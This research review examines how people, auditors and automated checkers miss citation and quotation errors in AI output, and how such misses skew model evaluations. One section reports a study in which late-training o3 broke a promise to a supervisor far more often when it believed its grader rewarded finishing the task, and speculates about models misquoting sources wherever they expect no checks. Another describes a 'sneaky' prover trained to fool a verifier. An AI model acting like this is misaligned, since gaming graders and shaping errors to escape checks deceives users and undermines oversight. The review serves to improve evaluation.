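Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, hired 34 people to judge the answers that four AI search engines gave to 1,450 queries. The judges rated how helpful each answer was before they checked its citations against the cited pages. They found the answers very helpful, but only 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

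| Search engine | Helpfulness (out of 5) | Citations that support their sentence | Sentences with full support | Similarity to the source's wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 44.1 |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 30.0 |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 22.3 |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 28.6 |

Liu, Zhang and Liang write that responses that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. Across the four search engines they compared, the correlation between helpfulness and citation accuracy is −0.96. Without Bing Chat it would be −0.78 on three points, which is very weak evidence. The correlation also compares engines with each other, so the most helpful answers from any one engine could still have the best citations.

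They also have an explanation that doesn't involve preference training. Bing Chat copied its sources most closely. Copied text nearly always matches the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution. The other three engines departed further from their sources, so their answers could be more useful but could also contain more errors.

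*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of having only four points because it analyses votes on individual answers. The researchers collected 12,652 votes from users who compared answers from two search-enabled models. Users favoured longer answers and answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model check whether each cited page supported, contradicted or was irrelevant to the claim it was cited for. They then estimated how strongly each kind of citation predicted the vote, using the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models.

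Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one ahead by one unit on the study's scale would have a 57.2% chance of winning if the lead were in supporting citations and 56.7% if it were in irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. A claim with an irrelevant citation is a quotation error, so voters apparently rewarded quotation errors almost as much as accurate citations. These votes would therefore provide little signal for training a reward model to distinguish between the two.

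This is the most direct evidence that ordinary approval fails to penalise miscitation, but it is a correlation. Voters may have liked answers with many irrelevant citations because those answers also contained more information. Miroyan and colleagues also didn't train a model on the votes, so they can't show that doing so would increase quotation errors.

Voters who know the subject may judge differently. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar platform for questions about the scientific literature. Its voters clearly preferred relevant citations that supported the text. Answer length also affected their votes less, with a coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.33 on Search Arena.

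In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé III and colleagues (2026) examined 12,249 comparisons of answers that 102 researchers had made on SciArena with access to the cited sources. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of citations from that of the answers' length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. Experts evidently don't reward padding with citations, but Hou and colleagues didn't check whether the sources supported the claims, so they can't show how well the experts detected quotation errors.

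In a much smaller set of 169 comparisons by researchers with PhDs, answers lost votes when the citation numbers in the text didn't match the reference list. A reader can see this kind of error without opening a source, so training on approval should reduce it.

Hou and colleagues also had four language models choose between the SciArena answers without access to the sources. All four favoured a variety of sources more strongly than people did. They differed in whether they favoured more citations, and Skywork, the only one built as a reward model, penalised extra citations by 12.8 points. So reward models that can't open sources don't all favour answers with more citations, although none of the four could check whether the citations were accurate.

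### Whether people miss more errors after further training

Readers can easily see when a model has declined to answer, but they have to detect a plausible wrong answer themselves. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, classified the answers of 32 models as correct, wrong or avoidant. Avoidant answers included refusals, evasions and text that didn't address the question. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information.

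Models that had been through instruction training, human feedback or both gave more correct answers than raw models did. They also gave more wrong ones, because they avoided far fewer questions. A hypothetical set of 100 hard questions shows how this affects a reader who misses 40% of wrong answers in both cases:

| | Correct | Avoidant | Wrong | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw model | 20 | 60 | 20 | 8 |
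| Trained model | 40 | 5 | 55 | 22 |

The trained model is right twice as often, and none of its wrong answers is harder to detect. But the reader misses almost three times as many errors, because failures that take some checking to find have replaced obvious ones.

This pattern isn't specific to preference training. Zhou and colleagues studied nine pairs of raw and trained models. Each pair shared the same earlier training, which separates the effect of the later training from that of size. Only the three Llama 2 pairs involved RLHF. In the six BLOOM pairs, the later training used examples of many tasks, without human preferences, and the same general pattern appeared. The newest models in the study date from 2023. Developers can also train models to decline more often, as Claude Opus 4.8's frequent refusals to supply a biomedical reference suggest.

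Zhou and colleagues also asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge whether answers were correct. They often accepted wrong answers, even on questions that people recognise as difficult. They were reasonably unlikely to do so only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, because those answers are simple to verify. The published results group these misses by question difficulty, not by how the model was trained, so they don't show that people miss a larger share of a trained model's errors.

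Question difficulty is a serious confound here. Training may leave errors mostly on hard questions, where people may miss them more often no matter who wrote the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that later models improved mainly on harder questions and still failed some easy ones, so the confound may be smaller than expected. A fair comparison would still need wrong answers to the same questions.

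Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) come closer to holding the error constant in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 people questions with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, they varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. General trust in AI can't explain this difference, because participants were judging an AI in every condition.

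Trust in AI may explain more of another result, that people overestimated how often the models were right. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Participants who were used to better answers from chatbots would have guessed too high even if the explanations hadn't misled them.

Steyvers and colleagues found that a model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigns to its own answer, separated right from wrong answers better than people could by reading the ordinary explanations. When the wording of the explanations matched the model's confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates became more realistic. So at least some of these models' errors were hard to detect because the explanations left out uncertainty they could have conveyed. The study didn't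 compare versions of a model with and without preference training, so it doesn't show whether that training caused the omission.

### Professionals checking AI drafts

Doctors have judged AI drafts alongside drafts by other doctors, a control that studies of ordinary users usually lack. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes a test with simulated patient records. Clinicians reported 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and another 12, apparently in the clinician-written ones.

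One of the AI's errors closely resembles a misquotation. In its summary, the AI attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to worsening diabetes. According to the record, the patient had tolerated the starting dose, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test that would show whether the diabetes had worsened. A clinician found the error by checking the full record. The dose had increased and only the reason was wrong, so someone who read the summary alone would have had little cause to doubt it.

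Readers can report similar numbers of errors in two sets of summaries even if the errors in one set are harder to find. For example, if the AI summaries contained 22 errors and the clinicians' summaries contained 12, the readers would have caught half of the AI's errors and all of the clinicians'.

Better prose doesn't always make readers think a text is more accurate. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises an experiment by Kaur and colleagues, in which 49 healthcare professionals judged 20 replies to patients, ten written by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They rated the AI's replies as significantly more readable and empathetic, but not significantly more accurate. With only 20 replies, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in rated accuracy.

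The professionals recognised 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors'. Their opinion of AI could therefore have influenced some ratings. A reader who suspects a machine wrote a reply might examine it more closely, which would hide any advantage it gained from fluent writing.

In practice, clinicians don't seem to accept such drafts automatically. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots they used few AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. The drafts also tended to be longer than the clinicians' own replies. Editing is only weak evidence of careful checking, because a clinician can shorten a message or change its tone and still leave a false statement in it.

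### Models that act on what their grader rewards

Training a model on rater approval could make its errors harder to detect even if the model had no information about its raters. A model could also infer what its grader checks and adapt to that, and some models now seem to do this.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning. They made two copies of each version. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

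| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers trained this belief into the model rather than stating the grader's preferences in its instructions, because a model that reads them there may suspect it is being tested. They also found a rising tendency to side with the grader across 14 coding evaluations, though its strength varied.

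The grader's habits would matter a great deal for citations. If a model predicts that its grader will look up references but never read them, it could cite real papers but misreport what they say. If it predicts that the grader will open every source, it would have an incentive to quote accurately. Errors would then be concentrated in the details the model predicts will go unchecked, and they would be especially hard to detect if later reviewers skip the same checks.

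Højmark and colleagues didn't test that prediction. They use "grader" for the automated process that scores a model's outputs, so more training on human approval might not have the same effect. They also didn't measure citations or how often people miss an error. The versions of o3 had no safety training, so the model OpenAI released may behave differently.

Researchers could adapt the method to citations fairly directly by training one copy of a model to believe that graders open every source and another to believe that graders check only whether the source exists. If the second copy misquoted sources more often, that would show that the model's quotation errors depend on the checks it expects.

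### Training that makes output easier to check

Training can also make it easier for people to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution to a problem was correct. They also trained a larger model in two roles, rewarding it as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. They repeated these steps so that the verifier kept learning from new misleading solutions.

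People with limited time then checked the solutions. As the provers were trained, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Both provers were rewarded for convincing the same kind of verifier. Rewarding solutions for being convincing therefore doesn't necessarily make them harder to check if the reward also requires them to be correct.

The sneaky prover is also some of the best evidence that training against an imperfect checker can produce errors that people miss. Its training differed importantly from preference training, because it received no reward for correct solutions. A model judged by ordinary raters can usually win approval by being right.

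The helpful prover's result also needs some caution, because a reader who accepts every solution becomes more accurate as more solutions are correct, without getting better at finding errors. The share of wrong solutions that people accept would better measure whether training made errors easier to detect.

In a version for citations, the verifier would have to see the cited source. A helpful prover could then learn to point to the exact passage that supports each claim, which would save a human reviewer most of the work. Without the source, the verifier could judge only whether a claim sounded plausible, and training would not reward the helpful prover for making the claim easier to check.

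## What follows for evaluation by reviewers

People often compare language models by asking reviewers to mark the errors in each model's outputs and then counting the marks. Suppose model A makes an error in 10% of its outputs and reviewers catch 60% of those errors. Model B makes an error in 8% of its outputs, but reviewers catch only 20% of them. If the reviewers raise no false alarms, the results are:

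| | Errors made | Detection rate | Errors reviewers see | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 60% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Model B | 8% | 20% | 1.6% | 6.4% |

B makes only a fifth fewer errors than A and has 60% more undetected errors, but judging by the marks, it appears almost four times as accurate.

### When reviewers rank two models correctly

Which model is better depends on how people use it. B makes fewer errors, so it is better if nobody checks the outputs. But if someone corrects every error that reviewers catch, A is better because fewer errors remain. Ranking the models by the reviewers' count puts B first in both cases, which is wrong only when the outputs go through review.

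If reviewers catch the same share of both models' errors, the count ranks the models correctly for both purposes. With unequal detection rates, it can still identify the model that makes fewer errors. When A makes more errors than B, the count correctly favours B as long as

errors made by A / errors made by B > detection rate for B / detection rate for A

In the example, the left side is 1.25 and the right side is 0.33. If the two detection rates were swapped, reviewers would see errors in 2.0% of A's outputs and 4.8% of B's, and would wrongly prefer A.

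The count can also favour a model that makes more errors and whose errors are harder to detect. With the original detection rates, B looks better than A at any error rate below 30%, but it leaves fewer undetected errors only if its error rate is below 5%. If B made errors in 20% of its outputs, twice as many as A, reviewers would still find errors in fewer of B's outputs (4%, compared with 6% for A).

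The same thing can happen with two versions of one model. If A is the old version and B the new one, reviewers report a 73% drop in errors when the true drop is 20%. Filtering and substitution during preference training could both lower the detection rate.

### Correcting the count for missed errors

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when a medical test misses some infections. A standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen. Applied to reviewers, it is

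estimated error rate = (share of outputs flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the detection rate, and specificity is the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept. If reviewers raise no false alarms, specificity is 1, and the formula reduces to the share of outputs flagged, divided by the detection rate.

A researcher could plant errors to estimate what fraction reviewers catch, then divide each model's observed error rate by that fraction. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors. If they also catch 60% of model A's real errors, the correction turns its observed rate of 6.0% into the true 10%. But if they catch only 20% of model B's real errors, the correction raises its observed rate from 1.6% to only 2.7%, when the true rate is 8%. Reviewers may well catch planted errors more easily than natural ones.

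Correcting both models' error counts with the same detection rate can't change their ranking, because it scales both counts by the same factor. The correction can fix a ranking only if the researcher has a separate detection rate for each model's natural errors. Measuring those rates requires finding the errors reviewers missed, which is the original problem.

False alarms make the estimate fragile when errors are rare. If reviewers also wrongly flag 2% of correct outputs, they flag 3.4% of B's outputs, and more than half of those flags are false alarms. With the right sensitivity and specificity, the formula still gives 8%. But if the researcher assumes a false alarm rate of 3%, the estimate falls to 2.6%, and at 4% it is negative. Even with the right values, a sample of 1,000 outputs leaves a margin of error of about 6 points.

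### Estimating unseen errors from two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with two reviewers who read the same document independently. Suppose the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If that reviewer also found half of all the errors, there are 20:

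total errors = found by first × found by second / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. The method is attractive because it needs no planted errors and nobody has to know the true answer in advance. But it is imprecise with numbers this small. An overlap of 5 would have given an estimated total of 24 errors, and an overlap of 7 a total of 17.

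The more serious problem is that errors neither reviewer can see don't affect any of the three counts. The document might contain another 30 misquotations that reviewers can detect only by checking the cited sources. If neither reviewer checks them, the estimate is still 20.

The estimate is also too low when some errors are merely harder to find. Suppose a document has 10 conspicuous errors that each reviewer catches 80% of the time and 10 hidden ones that each catches 20% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors and the two have 6.8 in common, which gives an estimate of 14.7 instead of 20. The estimate will be too high if one reviewer concentrates on statistics and the other on citations, because they will find few of the same errors.

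Having just one reviewer open the sources can fix much of this. Suppose the second reviewer checks every source and catches 80% of both kinds of error. The first still finds 10, the second finds 16, and they have 8 in common, which gives the correct total of 20 (10 × 16 ÷ 8). The estimate is right on average if one reviewer is equally likely to catch every error, regardless of which errors the other misses.

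### Checking a random sample against the sources

The most direct remedy is an audit, in which someone draws citations at random and compares each with its source. The number of citations needed depends on the expected error rate, p, and the acceptable margin of error:

sample size = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

To measure an error rate of 2% to within one percentage point, an auditor has to check about 750 citations. Halving the margin takes about 3,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error when the rate is 2%, the auditor has to check 149. So an auditor who finds no errors in 149 citations can rule out error rates above about 2%, but not lower ones.

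Xu and colleagues tested their citation software by checking a sample of 400 references that it had accepted as valid, and found no invalid ones. They chose the sample size to give a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which is very wide for such rare errors. Finding none in 400 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%. Among the 2.2 million references, that would be over 16,000 invalid ones, compared with the 739 they found. The true number is probably much lower, because the software had matched the title of each accepted reference to a real one, but the sample alone can't show that.

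Comparing two models takes even more work. An auditor would need about 3,200 outputs from each to have an 80% chance of telling A's 10% error rate from B's 8%. To find which model leaves fewer errors after review, the auditor can sample only outputs that reviewers accepted. Of those, 4.3% of A's and 6.5% of B's are wrong, so about 1,600 from each are enough to tell the models apart. Combined with the errors that reviewers caught, these samples also give the detection rate for each model's natural errors, which the Rogan–Gladen correction needs.

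Checking 500 citations can take two months. At that pace, the 750 citations would take three months, and 6,400 outputs with one citation each would take more than two years. Commercial legal databases often charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues, so 750 queries could cost $75,000 without a subscription.

Confirming that cited works exist can also take a lot of work. Xu and colleagues' 16 assistants spent a month checking 2,530 flagged references, most of which were false leads. 51% were valid, and another 19% pointed to websites or other non-academic sources.

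Audits have their own weaknesses. The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster, as they did in the Wikipedia articles that Wiki Education checked. An auditor therefore learns more from one citation in each of 750 documents than from 75 in each of ten. Auditors can also disagree about what counts as an error. If two specialists agree as well as those in the medical studies did, each may reject about 4 citations in 100 that the other accepts. With that much disagreement, even a large audit could not reliably measure a 2% rate of quotation errors.

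### What automated checkers find

Automated checkers could make audits much cheaper. The most detailed test in law is LePhantomCite, a Princeton benchmark that Liu and colleagues built from planted errors. A GPT-5 agent that searched a free legal database and the web detected 82.8% of the errors, though the rate varied greatly by the kind of error. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller open model, did nearly as well at looking up cases but much worse at reading them.

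| Planted error | GPT-5 agent | Qwen3.5-27B agent |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent case | 100% | 97% |
| Mismatched case name | 97% | 94% |
| Wrong page | 18.2% | 25.5% |
| Altered quotation | 83% | 33% |
| Misrepresented holding | 84.0% | 50% |

The overall figure of 82.8% may be a little too high. If each kind of error counts in proportion to its frequency in the dataset, GPT-5's average is about 78%. Liu and colleagues count flagged passages that match an error and divide by the number of errors, so two flags on the same error can count twice.

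The 84.0% for misrepresented holdings also needs some caution. By Liu and colleagues' counts, 258 of the dataset's 416 misrepresented holdings seem to come from a separate set of 300 short statements by older models, 86% of which were wrong. A checker that objected to every statement in that set would do very well, but real briefs mostly contain sound citations.

A checker that detects some kinds of error more reliably than others can reverse a ranking of models, just as reviewers can. Suppose that, per 100 citations, one drafting model invents 5 cases and another misrepresents 8 holdings. The Qwen agent would find about 4.8 of the first model's errors and 4.0 of the second's, so the second model would rank higher despite making more errors. The GPT-5 agent would find 5.0 and 6.7, which gives the correct order.

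### False alarms at realistic error rates

The GPT-5 agent's F1 score was only 60.5%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flagged passages that really contain an error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision was 47.6%, so more than half of the flags were false alarms. GPT-5 without the search tools had 42.9% precision and 63.1% recall, so searching improved both.

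Precision would probably be far worse on real documents. About a quarter of the citations in the benchmark contain an error. The published figures imply that the agent wrongly flagged very roughly 30% of the sound citations, assuming one flag per citation. In a brief with 100 citations, 2 of them wrong, it would find one or two errors and raise about 29 false alarms. With this agent, clerks would spend most of their time clearing good citations if courts screened filings automatically on arrival, as Liu and colleagues suggest in a summary of their work.

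Gaps in the free database explain only a small part of the false alarms. The test excerpts included 129 genuine citations that the database lacked. GPT-5 flagged 31 of them, but it raised perhaps 300 false alarms in total. Qwen3.5-27B flagged 85, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof of fabrication.

The agent is also slow. It took an average of 16.9 steps per excerpt, even though half of the excerpts contained no more than two citations. It reached its limit of 30 steps in over a third of the excerpts, often after repeating failed searches. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so a full check would take thousands of steps. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may well be more efficient and accurate.

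Checkers for academic references have similar trouble with false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five of them on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 faulty.

| Tool | Faulty references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
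| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference but flagged half of the real ones. HalRef flagged about three quarters of each kind, so its flags did not help distinguish faulty references from real ones, and no correction formula could recover an error rate from them. HalRef was built for one family of conference papers and may do better on those. The test is small, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from a single document. All five tools compare references with database records, so they could not detect a quotation error.

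Asking a model directly whether a reference is valid worked even worse. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references, one at a time, with web search switched on. The models were right 38% of the time on average, while random guessing would give 50%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% by calling almost everything invalid, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

Scores that far below chance are odd, since reversing all of Claude 4's verdicts would raise its accuracy from 27% to 73%. The references came from Xu and colleagues' audit of printed papers, and the valid ones may have been ones that software had already failed to match, which would make them unusually misleading. Counting unusable answers as wrong could also lower the scores. GPT-5 scored only 36% here, yet the GPT-5 agent caught every non-existent case on the legal benchmark. How well a model checks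 citations seems to depend heavily on its search tools and on the citations themselves.

Schneider (2025), in *the handling and citing of the scientific literature is not an afterthought*, describes work with Janina Sarol and others, who annotated citations in biomedical papers and used language models to look for quotation errors. Annotated citations let researchers measure how often a checker detects errors that authors really made, rather than planted ones.

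### Model judges and shared blind spots

Evaluators often replace or supplement human reviewers with a language-model judge. A judge trained on human preferences may miss the same errors that people miss. Voters on Search Arena, for example, rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones, so training a judge on those votes would do little to help it distinguish the two.

Capture-recapture would also underestimate the number of errors if both detectors tend to miss the same ones. Suppose a document contains 100 errors, of which human reviewers catch 30 and a model judge catches 50. If their detections are independent, both catch about 15 of the same errors, and the formula gives the correct total, 30 × 50 / 15 = 100. But if the judge catches all 30 of the human reviewers' errors plus 20 others, the formula gives 30 × 50 / 30 = 50. The evaluator would conclude that all the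 errors had been found, when half remained.

Model judges that open the cited sources don't depend only on how convincing the text sounds, and they may miss different errors than people do. The GPT-5 agent found errors in old appellate briefs that the lawyers had overlooked. To measure the overlap, researchers could give people and model judges the same errors and count how many both miss.

Judging is harder when there is no source to check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals where a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

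Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

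Some of the models' mistakes were systematic. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5's choices matched the researchers' on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure comes from the same setup as the overall 60%, Fable 5 matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

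These results suggest that models don't simply reproduce expert preferences, at least for research proposals, though that doesn't make them good independent judges. The benchmark measures agreement with the experts, not whether the research would have succeeded, so it can't show whether the experts were right. A model with a perfect score would have any blind spot the experts share. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web.

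Models can do much better when experimental results are used to judge their work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments for eight AI research problems and draw conclusions from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score while using less than half the computing time on experiments. The two results don't conflict, because designing experiments is a different skill from judging proposals. *TasteVal* scores models by what their experiments achieve, so a persuasive proposal gets no credit if the experiment fails.

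### What reviewers are still needed for

A source check can show that a claim matches the cited work, but not that the claim belongs in the text. Bing Chat's accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution would have passed such a check. Reviewers also notice when an explanation is hard to follow or an argument skips a step.

However, human judgements of quality are noisy. In the *TASTE* study, researchers' initial preferences agreed with those of other researchers only 53% of the time. After discussion, agreement was 49%, but it was 68% for judgements in which the researcher was strongly confident. Evaluators could therefore ask reviewers how confident they are, and give less weight to less confident judgements.

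Reviewers could score relevance and clarity while auditors separately check accuracy against the sources. Adding the two scores together would let good writing offset false claims. A safer rule is to count reviewers' approval only for outputs that pass the source check. Under that rule, a paragraph with the false claim about nurses and strokes would get no credit, however well it read. If the model replaced the claim with an accurate sentence about blood pressure, the paragraph would pass the check, and a reviewer would then have to decide whether that sentence would help someone who had asked about strokes.
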